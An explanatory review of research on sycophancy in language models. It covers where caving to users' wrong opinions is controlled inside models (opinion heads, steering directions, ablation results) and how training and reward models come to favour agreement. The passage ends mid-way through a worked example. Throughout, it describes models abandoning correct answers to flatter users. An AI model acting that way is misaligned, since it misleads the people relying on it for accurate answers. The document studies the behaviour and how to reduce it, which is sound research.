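# When sycophancy is controlled from a few places in a language model: a shared pathway or the source of the behaviour?

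## Sycophancy, internal pathways and three meanings of "where it comes from"

Sycophancy in a language model means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy, or of what the model would otherwise say. Multiple-choice questions show this most clearly. Suppose a model receives a science question with four options and correctly answers D, helium. The user repeats the question and adds "I think the answer is B". The model now answers B, hydrogen, although the added sentence contains no evidence about either element. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses this example, in slightly different words, to introduce its experiments on open models.

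Caving means giving up a correct answer for a wrong one that the user or the prompt suggests. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, measure how often a model switches to the wrong option named in the user's remark, counting only questions it answers correctly without the remark. That restriction makes a large difference. When Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, challenged the answers of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, 21% of all its answers went from correct to incorrect, which is about two in five of the answers that were initially correct. Another 11% went from incorrect to correct, which is not a fault. A model should take account of its prompt, and *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) attributes the error to giving too much weight to unsupported assertions.

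Several groups have found that a few components inside a model control much of its tendency to give in to users. Whether these components are the source of the behaviour is disputed, partly because "source" can mean the training, the changes that training made in the model, or events inside the model as it processes one prompt.

### What happens inside a model

A language model takes a text and gives a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word, part of a word or single symbol). In the helium example, the prompt stops where the answer letter has to come, so the model's choice depends on the logits of four letters. The model caves when the logit of B overtakes that of D.

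Two kinds of numbers produce these scores: weights and activations. Training adjusts the weights, which are the same for every text. The model computes activations anew for each text. In a frozen model, the weights no longer change, but the activations still differ from prompt to prompt.

The computation runs through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Each token has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to the list. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the stream as an interpretation of the token that the model revises from layer to layer, beginning with a context-free first guess. Written out, the state of the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum:

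h(ℓ) = h(0) + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added

Multi-layer perceptrons and attention heads do the adding. Multi-layer perceptrons work on one token's list at a time. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and each layer has several of them. For example, the word "bank" on its own suggests money, but if "mud" and "fish" occur earlier in the text, attention heads can bring that information to the position of "bank" and shift its interpretation towards a river.

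The user's opinion, B, appears at one position in the text, and the model forms its answer at the last position. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) formally describes a model whose components communicate only through the residual stream, and in which only attention heads take in information from other positions. Because of this design, the user's opinion can affect the answer only through some set of attention heads, but that set could contain five heads or several hundred.

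Researchers also describe activations geometrically. A list of a few thousand numbers is a point in a space with a few thousand dimensions, and many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions in that space. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, the further a point lies along a "furriness" direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as being about something furry. This is a well-supported hypothesis. If it holds for agreement with the user, then activations will differ along some direction between runs where the model gives in and runs where it doesn't, and an experimenter can look for that direction.

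### Ablation, steering and activation patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution while the model runs, by replacing the component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. Like a lesion in a brain, it tests whether a behaviour depends on the missing part. If the model answers D despite the user's remark once a certain head is ablated, then caving on this question needed that head. The experimenter must also check that the model still answers ordinary questions, because a badly damaged model does not cave either.

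Steering adds a direction to the activations, much as an electrode adds current. Genadi and colleagues write the operation as

h′ = h + α · σ · w/‖w‖

where h is the original activation, w the direction, ‖w‖ its length, σ a scaling factor and α the strength that the experimenter chooses. They obtain w from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell the activations of caving runs from those of other runs. A positive α should produce more caving and a negative α less. Steering addresses sufficiency: does acting on this site alone produce the behaviour? Suppose the model hears "I think the answer is B" and keeps to D. If a push along w makes it answer B, the push was enough in that setting. With no remark in the prompt, the same push could hardly produce B in particular, because a general direction for agreement does not specify a letter.

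Strong steering can also produce behaviour that never occurs otherwise. Beckmann and Queloz recount an experiment in which researchers held a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge.

Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output in another, which shows what the component carries. In the helium example it goes like this. The experimenter runs the plain question and stores the activations, then runs the question with the user's remark and overwrites the output of one head with the stored value. The two prompts differ only in the remark, so a return to D means that the head was carrying something about the remark. Chen and colleagues express the result as a fraction. Let Δ be the score of D minus the score of B. Then

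recovery = (Δ patched − Δ with remark) / (Δ plain − Δ with remark)

In a made-up example, Δ is 4 on the plain question, −2 with the remark and 1 after the patch, so recovery is 3/6, or one half. A recovery of zero means the patch did nothing, and a recovery of one means it fully restored the plain answer.

The meaning of "something about the remark" depends on the choice of prompts. Chen and colleagues add a comparison in which no user gives an opinion but the option labels are swapped, so that helium is now option B. The model correctly answers B. A head that matters in both this comparison and the one with the remark probably helps retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give, while a head that matters only when the prompt contains an opinion probably carries the opinion. Patching can't detect components that behave identically in both runs of a comparison, however much the answer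 depends on them.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Suppose two heads each carry the user's opinion and either one is enough to sway the answer. Ablating either head alone then changes nothing, so a test of necessity misses both. If the model instead needs both heads, supplying the opinion to only one has no effect, so a test of sufficiency misses both. Some models also contain backup heads, which do little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its work.

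### How training sets the weights

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a large amount of web text, and each error slightly changes its weights. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet respond to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that is given "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

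Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model to predict the next token, now on selected demonstrations in which an assistant answers a user. The model learns the question-and-answer format and some basic skills from these demonstrations.

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers can use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a single score. Or they can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

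In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If a reward model supplies the scores, developers usually subtract a penalty from them when the model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and the language model can exploit its errors. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a reward only when a check confirms that the answer is correct, which suits mathematics and instructions that a program can test.

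Developers of the leading commercial models run many rounds of these stages and do not publish the full details. The main open exception here is Tülu 3 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which starts from Meta's base model and goes through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. The team released the version produced by each stage, so anyone can compare how much the model caves before and after a given kind of training.

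A tendency to agree can enter a model at several points in training. In the common explanation, which Gupta and colleagues summarize, raters can prefer answers that agree with them, a reward model can learn that preference, and optimization against the reward model can strengthen it. A training signal is anything that training rewards or imitates, including demonstrations and web text. Training pressure is the push that a training signal exerts on the weights towards some behaviour. This pressure exists only during training, and a frozen model keeps what earlier training left in its weights.

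### Three senses of "source"

There are three explanations for why the model said B, and they could all be true. The first is the training signal, since raters had tended to mark agreeable answers as better. The second is that training on those ratings changed certain weights. The third is the computation upstream of the pathway (the set of heads or directions through which the model expresses the behaviour). During this run, earlier layers represented the user's remark as a reason to favour an option and passed that on to the heads that wrote the answer. "Localized" and "distributed" mean something different for each explanation.

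| Sense of "source" | Localized | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A small, identifiable part of the data or one reward accounts for the caving; without it, training would not produce the behaviour | Many demonstrations, comparisons and rewards each favour agreement a little |
| Weight changes | Reversing the changes in a few heads or layers reverses the caving that training added | The changes lie across much of the model, and reversing any few of them does little |
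| Upstream computation in one run | A few components turn the user's remark into a preference for B | Many components contribute, and their effects meet only later |

The boundary between the pathway and the upstream computation depends on which heads the experimenter picks. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chen and colleagues found that the user's opinion starts to influence the last position around layer 12, whereas the answer becomes readable there only after layer 16. An experimenter who patched only the late heads could restore D and mistake those heads for the origin of the caving, even though the opinion had arrived several layers earlier. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this happens because the stored output of a late component already reflects everything the earlier layers did in the run it came from.

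A behaviour can be localized in one sense and distributed in another. Suppose that eight heads carry the user's B to the last position and that resetting them brings back D. The pathway within the run is then narrow, but training may not have changed those heads. It may instead have altered earlier layers, so that a remark that once had little effect on those heads now has a large one. Gupta and colleagues report a pattern of this kind in multiple-choice tests. Resetting eight heads undid most of the caving in three models, yet copying the base model's query and output weights (which help determine where a head attends and what it adds) back into such heads barely changed it. They conclude only that those particular weights do not hold the difference between the base model and the trained one.

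The opposite mismatch is also possible. A single batch of comparisons from raters who liked agreement would be a localized training signal, but a training step computed from that batch can slightly adjust nearly every weight in the model. And a training signal that faintly favours agreement in a million places may still act through one short chain of heads, if that is the easiest route in the base model. Ablation, steering and patching are experiments on a frozen model, so they provide direct evidence only about the last row of the table. Conclusions about the other two rows also require evidence about how the model came to have its weights.

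When changing a few heads or directions switches much of a model's caving on or off, the result can be interpreted in three ways. The first is that the behaviour is superficial, meaning that the model still has the correct answer and a small targeted change can remove the caving. The second is that these places are a final common pathway, through which pressure from the whole training signal has to pass to affect what the model does, so blocking them leaves that pressure intact. The third is that being able to control a behaviour at some place does not show that the behaviour is located there.

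## The view that a behaviour controlled from a few places is easy to remove

The view that sycophancy is superficial rests on an argument with four steps:

1. A few heads or directions control much of a model's sycophancy.
2. Changing them leaves the model's knowledge and its other abilities intact.
3. The sycophancy is therefore a thin addition to a model that already has the right answer.
4. Developers can therefore take it out without retraining the rest of the model.

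Experiments can check the first two steps directly. The other two are inferences, and the researchers whose results support the argument mostly do not make them. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) use the strongest wording. The subtitle of *A Few Bad Neurons* refers to correcting sycophancy "surgically", and their method "updates only the neurons most responsible for a given behavior" (a neuron is a single unit of a multi-layer perceptron). Genadi and colleagues conclude that "simple, targeted linear interventions" can mitigate sycophancy. Chen, Ying and colleagues, who ran the helium experiment, write that acting on a few early heads can substantially reduce it. Mitigating or reducing a behaviour does not necessarily remove it, and none of these statements is about how training produced the behaviour.

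The argument is most persuasive when it comes with a mechanism. Suppose the user's opinion enters the model through one set of heads and the model looks up the answer with a different set. Cutting the opinion heads should then leave the look-up heads able to find the right answer. Steps 2 and 3 would follow from how the model works, and a developer would have a reason to expect a clean removal. Chen, Ying and colleagues found something close to this.

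### How few the sites are

Chen, Huang and colleagues began this line of work in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), which tested chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. After each answer, the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?". Llama-2-13B admitted a mistake on 99.92% of questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.11%. The team then replaced each attention head's output, one head at a time, with its output from a run in which the user agreed with the model. They measured how much this reduced the preference for an apology over "Yes, I'm sure". About 4% of the heads had a noteworthy effect, and ablating them one after another cut the rate of apologies from 100% to 18%. The team also retrained only these heads, which they call pinpoint tuning. This reduced sycophancy at least as much as retraining the whole model, with little loss in arithmetic and coding.

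However, the fall to 18% is in apologies, and a model can apologize without giving up its answer. In one of Genadi and colleagues' examples, the steered model begins its second answer with "My apologies" and then correctly repeats that T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus.

Chen, Ying and colleagues measured the answer itself, using science questions from 15 subjects of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. They ran each question in the three versions used in the helium example: the plain question, the deceptive run with the user's wrong opinion, and the label-swapped run with no opinion.

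Patching the residual stream one layer at a time showed that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the user's opinion reaches the last position around layer 12, before the model starts to retrieve its answer at layer 17.

Next they patched single heads and compared each head's effect in the deceptive run with its effect in the label-swapped run. The two effects were closely correlated among the late heads, at 0.85 (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). Among the early heads the correlation was 0.26, and some of them mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. The team calls these early heads opinion heads and the late ones answer-retrieval heads.

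Two further tests support the division. In the first, classifiers trained on the output of the opinion heads could identify the user's wrong answer in the deceptive run but detected little about the correct one. Classifiers trained on the output of the answer-retrieval heads could identify whichever answer the model was about to give. In the second test, moving a single answer-retrieval head's output from one trivia question into an unrelated one made the first question's wrong answer much more likely. Moving an opinion head's output had about one fifth of that effect. An opinion head seems to carry a pointer that later layers use to look up the user's preferred answer in the prompt. This would explain the smaller effect, since the pointer has little to refer to in an unrelated prompt.

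Changing a few heads prevents most caving. In Llama, copying the plain-run output into four opinion heads, out of 1,024 heads in the model, reduced caving from 100% to 13.5%. The starting figure is 100% because the test included only questions on which the model caves. The opinion signal is spread more widely in the other two models. Copying into ten heads reduced caving to 18.6% in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma needed twenty heads, about 3% of its total, to reach 13.1%.

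The same opinion heads also work outside multiple-choice tests. Eight of the ten most influential heads in Llama were the same in each of three other settings: when the model answered trivia questions in its own words, when the user objected in a second turn and named another answer, and when the user only described the wrong answer, for example calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". These heads therefore do more than copy letters.

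The result differed when the user asked "Are you sure?", which expresses doubt without naming an alternative. Only four of the ten top heads were the same, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Several of the heads that mattered only in this case encoded the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. So Llama gives in by at least two routes, each with its own short list of heads. This matters when comparing the studies, because Chen, Huang and colleagues and Genadi and colleagues both used the "Are you sure?" challenge. An edit fitted to one kind of pressure could leave much of the other in place.

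Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ran the test in the opposite direction, ablating every attention head and then restoring a few. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two of 208 heads brought back the full sycophancy rate of 32%. In Phi-4, restoring one of 1,600 heads created far more sycophancy than the intact model shows (41% versus 1%). In Mistral-7B, restoring the top heads never made the model agree.

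Genadi and colleagues compared steering at different places in two small models. They asked the models questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions, challenged each answer, and trained probes on every part of the network. The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the challenge.

| What they changed | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
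| Nothing | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Attention heads, probe direction | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Multi-layer perceptrons, probe direction | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream, probe direction | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Attention heads, random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| A system prompt that asks the model to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |

Steering a small group of middle-layer heads worked best in both models. In Gemma, a probe at layer 15 distinguished runs where the model caved from other runs with 99.6% accuracy, yet steering along the residual stream did nothing useful. A behaviour can therefore be easy to detect in a place where steering has little effect on it.

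But head steering has only a modest effect. It halved caving in Llama and cut it by about a sixth in Gemma. On MMLU, it took Gemma from 52.0% to 44.4% and Llama from 63.9% to 58.8%. A plain instruction to be truthful worked as well for Llama (58.3%). On a set of school science questions, Gemma barely changed.

The direction does not have to be chosen precisely either. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested two larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B, on 300 philosophical questions. In each, the user states a view and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches the view. The team built a sycophancy direction from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and compared it with ready-made directions for roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate. Each role direction captures how the model's activations differ when it plays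 that role.

On average, the three role directions achieved 68% of the purpose-built direction's effect in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, measured by how strongly the model preferred the answer matching the user's view. They were nearly perpendicular to the purpose-built direction, and in Qwen even random directions produced part of the effect. Actual choices changed less than these percentages suggest. The purpose-built direction lowered Qwen's rate of siding with the user by 20.9 percentage points, from 84% to about 63%, and the Judge direction lowered it by 4.4 points.

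A few sites control much of the caving on factual questions, at least in some models of 7 to 9 billion weights and when the user states an opinion outright. For other kinds of pressure and in other models, the control is weaker or requires more attention heads.

### Whether the rest of the model stays intact

Patching replaces only the part of a head's output that depends on the user's remark, whereas ablation also removes whatever else the head does. Ablation is therefore the harder test of whether the model's knowledge survives, and Chen, Ying and colleagues ran it as well.

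Ablating a single opinion head in Llama raised accuracy under the deceptive prompt by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the plain question by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma the gains were smaller, up to 16.0 and 17.8 points, and the losses were at most 4.9 and 5.3 points. The team then removed heads one after another, starting with those that gave the best combination of the two accuracies when ablated alone. Removing a small set eliminated most of the caving and changed plain accuracy very little, although Mistral and Gemma again needed broader sets. This is good evidence that the model can still find the answer without its opinion heads. However, the test covers only the choice of one letter on questions the model had already answered correctly, not long conversations, writing, or prompts in which the model ought to rely on what the user has told it.

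Genadi and colleagues found that first answers, before any challenge, stayed about as accurate under head steering (52.4% against 54.8% in Gemma, and 51.8% against 51.2% in Llama). Second answers became 11 to 12 points more accurate in both models. The published rates imply that, for every 100 questions, steering reduced the number of correct answers that Llama abandoned from about 27 to 13, while the number of wrong answers that it corrected hardly changed. In Gemma, abandoned answers only fell from about 21 to 19, while corrected answers rose from about 11 to 18. The Llama result fits the idea of removing caving from a model that otherwise stays the same. In Gemma, steering mostly made the model better at correcting its mistakes, which is welcome but different from removing caving.

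Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) report the largest reductions, in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*. They gave five models of 8 billion weights an MMLU question together with an invented expert who endorses a wrong option. They used an attribution method called integrated gradients to find the five tokens that pushed the model hardest towards its answer, then blanked out those tokens and recorded how the activations changed at the last position. They averaged these changes over up to 50 sycophantic cases to get a steering direction, which they applied at a single layer. Sycophancy fell in all 30 combinations of model and prompt layout, in the best case from 96.1% to 25.1%.

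That figure needs care, because the questions have four options. Each question appears three times, once with each wrong option as the expert's choice. If a model ignored the expert completely and answered a share *a* of the questions correctly, its wrong answers would still coincide with the expert's in one of the three versions:

rate of matching the expert = (1 − a) / 3

A model that ignores the expert and is right 60% of the time would match the expert's answer on 13% of the prompts. It would match on 25% only if its accuracy fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing. So a steered model that matches on 25% either still defers to the expert on many questions or has stopped answering properly.

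Nguyen and colleagues show that steering can stop a model from following the expert, but they don't show that the model's knowledge survives. Their lowest rates of matching the expert cluster near 25%, which they take as a sign that steering drives different models into a similar state in which deference is largely suppressed. But three combinations, from two different models, end at exactly 24.3%, and a model that gave the same letter to every question could produce that. The tables for the steering experiment give only the matching rate, not accuracy. The team also chose the layer and strength for each model by looking for the lowest matching rate, which would favour a setting that breaks the model.

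Kelkar and colleagues ran a small check for damage from steering, giving Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. The model gave the correct fact for all 16, both without steering and when steered with either the Skeptic or the Judge direction. An AI model graded the answers afterwards, with access to the condition each came from. The team states that it did not test general capabilities.

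Other experiments found that removing the behaviour can also remove a useful skill. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) reports that ablating 20 neurons in Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, reduced caving under repeated pressure from 36.7% to zero on 30 questions. But on 200 separate questions containing a false assumption, ablating just ten neurons reduced the rate at which the model corrected the assumption from 51.5% to zero. The same neurons supported both giving in to users and correcting them. In a 4-billion-weight model of the same family, sycophancy was spread more widely.

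*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reaches a related conclusion by a different method. The experimenters searched for weights that support sycophancy but matter little for behaviours they wanted to keep, and set those weights to zero. They found that sycophancy and the general ability to revise an answer based on the prompt depend on some of the same weights. A model that no longer gives in to bare assertions may therefore also respond less to good evidence, so the intervention may do more harm than the accuracy scores show.

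Retraining a few components also has mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues retrained about 3% of the neurons in Gemma-2-2B, then tested the model on two-option questions in which one option matches the user's view. The model's rate of choosing that option fell from 91.3% to 50.0% on questions about language research and from 90.4% to 50.2% on philosophy. On questions of opinion, a model that ignores the user would choose the matching option roughly 50% of the time. On politics, however, the rate rose from 50.2% to 79.6%.

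The same team applied pinpoint tuning to 48 heads of this model and got almost no change: the figure went from 91.3% to 89.8% on language research and stayed at 90.4% on philosophy. The original pinpoint tuning used larger models and a different kind of question, so this failure doesn't refute it, but it does mean that tuning a few influential heads is not yet a dependable way to remove sycophancy.

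### From switching it off to saying where it came from

Even if the evidence had shown that four heads control all caving and can be removed without side effects, it would not follow that caving is a small addition to a model that already has the right answer.

Part of the difficulty is the phrase "already has the right answer". Chen, Ying and colleagues ensured this in their experiment by discarding every question that the model got wrong by itself, and every question on which it lost track of the answer when they reordered the options. Llama caved to at least one wrong opinion on 32.8% of the remaining questions. Filtering the questions this way is sensible for studying caving, but a model also gets questions it can't answer. In Genadi and colleagues' test, Gemma-3's first answer was wrong on nearly half of the questions, and a model that resists its user on those questions keeps its own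 mistake. The philosophical questions used by Kelkar and colleagues have no agreed answer to return to.

Even when a model can answer a question, it may not have found the answer before it agrees with a user's wrong one. When Llama caved to a stated opinion, its answer-retrieval heads carried the user's answer. This suggests that the opinion redirected the search before it reached the correct answer, rather than that the model found the correct answer and then overruled it. Ablation leaves the ability to find the answer intact. The "Are you sure?" case is closer to the popular picture of a model that knows better and gives in, since some heads there do encode the correct answer. But by then the correct answer is also in the conversation, as the model's own first reply.

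An intervention can work at a few places in a model even when the rest of the computation is much larger. When the user refers to hydrogen only as the lightest and most abundant element, the signal passes through the same opinion heads, but some part of the model has to connect that description with option B. An effective site can also come late in the process. Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 28, while Chen, Ying and colleagues found that the same model starts to retrieve its answer at layer 17. Steering so late probably changes an answer that is already forming, so it can lower the rate of deference without changing whatever made the model defer.

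Most of these experiments also suppress the behaviour rather than remove it. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the caving returns as soon as the experimenter stops adding the direction.

The evidence is weakest on where the behaviour came from. None of the ablation or steering experiments varies the training, and their results fit several training histories equally well. Chen, Ying and colleagues found that the opinion heads already exist in the base model and that later training strengthens their effect, so they do not look like a separate part added at the end. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that at least 75,000 preference comparisons were needed to produce the full level of sycophancy, and describes it as "a diffuse signal in the data". That experiment used a different model, but finding four decisive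 heads in a frozen network does not rule out a diffuse origin in the training data.

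## The view that the few places are a final common pathway for training pressure

If sycophancy has many sources in the training data, that may even be a reason to expect a few heads to control it, because many separate influences have to reach the output by the same route. The idea of a final common pathway comes from research on reflexes at the start of the twentieth century.

### The motor neuron on which many reflexes converge

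The British physiologist Charles Sherrington described the two ends of a reflex in his 1904 Yale lectures, which became *The Integrative Action of the Nervous System*. A reflex begins with a sensory neuron that carries signals from only one spot, such as a point on the skin, and ends with a motor neuron that makes muscle fibres contract. Signals from anywhere in the body must pass through this last neuron to move those fibres, so Sherrington called it the final common path.

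Sherrington's evidence included the scratch reflex in dogs whose spinal cords he had cut off from the brain. Irritating any point in a large saddle-shaped area of the back made the hind leg scratch. Two stimuli 8 centimetres apart, each too weak to cause scratching alone, caused it together. When he stimulated two points in alternation, the leg kept its usual rhythm of about four strokes a second, but the strokes could become larger. If the two points had acted on separate motor neurons, two overlapping rhythms should have appeared in the muscle. He concluded that practically all the motor neurons involved served every point in the area.

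Influences on the path can also oppose each other. The International Brain Research Organization's *The History of Reflexes Part 2* (2018) describes Sherrington's diagram of a knee muscle, in which some reflexes excite the motor neurons, others inhibit them, and the cell body combines these effects in a kind of sum.

Cutting the nerve to the scratching muscle would stop the dog from scratching with that muscle, wherever its back itched. It would not affect the itch or the connections between the skin and the spinal cord.

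### The argument applied to a language model

Whichever part of training made a model agreeable, it can affect the answer only through heads that carry the user's opinion to the last position and later components that turn that opinion into an answer letter.

Suppose that training includes demonstrations in which an assistant goes along with its user, ratings from people who liked hearing that they were right, and a score for being supportive. If an attention head already carries the user's opinion to the last position, making the model rely on it a little more raises agreement in all three cases. Each training step changes weights most where a small change affects the result most, so all three influences would tend to strengthen this existing route rather than create separate ones. Sycophancy would then be controlled from a few places even though several parts of training had caused it.

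In this argument, influences converge both during training and when the model runs, and Sherrington's work is a model only for the second. When a language model runs, several features of a prompt can act through the same heads, as several points on the skin act through the same motor neurons. There is good evidence for this from Gupta and colleagues, who reset eight heads in each of three models. Those heads carried the effect of four kinds of cue: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an earlier example with the wrong label. Resetting them reversed 69% to 92% of the answer changes, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight heads.

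The other convergence happens during training, when many examples adjust the same weights. This happens before the model is finished, so a route that four kinds of cue share in the finished model does not show how many examples, or what kinds, led the model to use it.

The weakest step is the claim that influences must pass through a few shared components. A muscle fibre receives input only from its motor neuron, but a language model has many heads working in parallel, and the user's opinion could travel through many of them. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), which distinguishes several modes of sycophancy, found a compact signal that is not a bottleneck. Adding a mode's directions to neutral runs produced 86% of the corresponding change in behaviour for one mode and 98% for another. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs changed the behaviour by less than 7%, apparently because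 the model also represented the information elsewhere. An experimenter therefore has to show that a site is necessary in each model before calling it a final common pathway.

### How training comes to reward agreement

The other half of the argument is that many parts of the training signal favour agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected to train its assistants. They took 15,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. Then they fitted a formula to the human choices:

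P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1, 0 or −1, depending on which response has more of the feature, and each α is that feature's importance. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that the team had held back, about as many as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion weights.

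In this data, matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response was preferred, though not always the best. But no single feature changed the probability of a preference by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

The team also tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

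Optimizing against this preference model had mixed effects. When the team sampled up to 32 responses and kept the highest-scoring one, the model repeated users' mistakes less often and its answers shifted less towards their opinions. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated their mistakes more often. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed too.

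Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when optimization should increase agreement and when it should reduce it. They start from a base model that gives each possible response y some probability, a reward r(y), and a number β for how strongly training optimizes the reward. If training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the base model, the best possible result is

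trained probability of y = base probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. High-reward responses become more common, and more so the larger β is.

Now take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the base model's responses that agree with it. Let m₁ be the average of e^(β·r) over the agreeing responses, and m₀ the average over the rest. Then

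change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. When optimization is weak, this means that agreeing responses must receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimization, agreement can increase even if its average reward is lower, because a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can outweigh all the others.

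The factor p(1 − p) also matters. If agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0 and β is 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time would agree 40% of the time after optimization, and one that agreed 1% of the time would agree 2.7% of the time. Optimization amplifies what the model already does sometimes, so Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to the learned reward and, behind it, to the raters' preferences.

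Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one can create this difference in reward. In the commonest kind of reward model, the sign of the difference depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose the agreeing response. This average can differ from a majority vote. If the agreeing response wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, and 1% of the time in the tenth, the average is

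0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60) ≈ −0.09

so the reward would favour correction even though raters lean towards agreement in most pairs.

Shapira and colleagues then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question containing a user's mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring of several responses made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others. The theory assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimization, but this test supports its main prediction.

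Later work found that human preferences are a weaker influence than the usual explanation implies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) graded how far responses in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreeable responses came from cases where the user was right. When a user's moral claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, but Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it.

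The same team found another influence in automated grading. They chose 20 attractive qualities, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that tended to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus wrote a grading rubric for each without mentioning sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that avoid contentious corrections even when the user has the facts wrong. The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, on each rubric and on a rubric for the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was 0.3 points after ten steps and grew throughout training. The result shows that a reward for something else can contain a small incentive to agree, but not how common this is, because 20 randomly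 chosen qualities gave differences in both directions.

Earlier training stages may matter more than either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed several open models through training and found that sycophancy was largely established by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often changed it little. Demonstration datasets were much larger than preference datasets, and in every model family the four datasets that most strongly activated the sycophancy directions contained demonstrations. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that very few training examples look sycophantic on their own. Filtering the data did not prevent sycophancy in its experiments, which suggests that the model learns the behaviour from the data as a whole.

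This evidence supports the view that sycophancy has a broad source in the training signal, at least in ordinary post-training. But the effects are small, differ between datasets and sometimes go in the opposite direction, and none of these measurements shows that they combine in the same attention heads.

### A worked example

A made-up model with one pathway illustrates the argument. The model either agrees or disagrees with the user. The prompt contains ten cues, such as a confident tone or a stated opinion, and each adds 0.2 to a single quantity s, so s = 2. The logit for agreement is 1.5 × s = 3, which gives a probability of agreeing of σ(3) = 0.95. Ablating s lowers the logit to 0 and the probability to 0.50. An experimenter who saw this drop would report that one site controls the behaviour.

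Now train the ablated model with a reward of 1 for agreeing and 0 for disagreeing. The expected reward is

1 × P + 0 × (1 − P) = P

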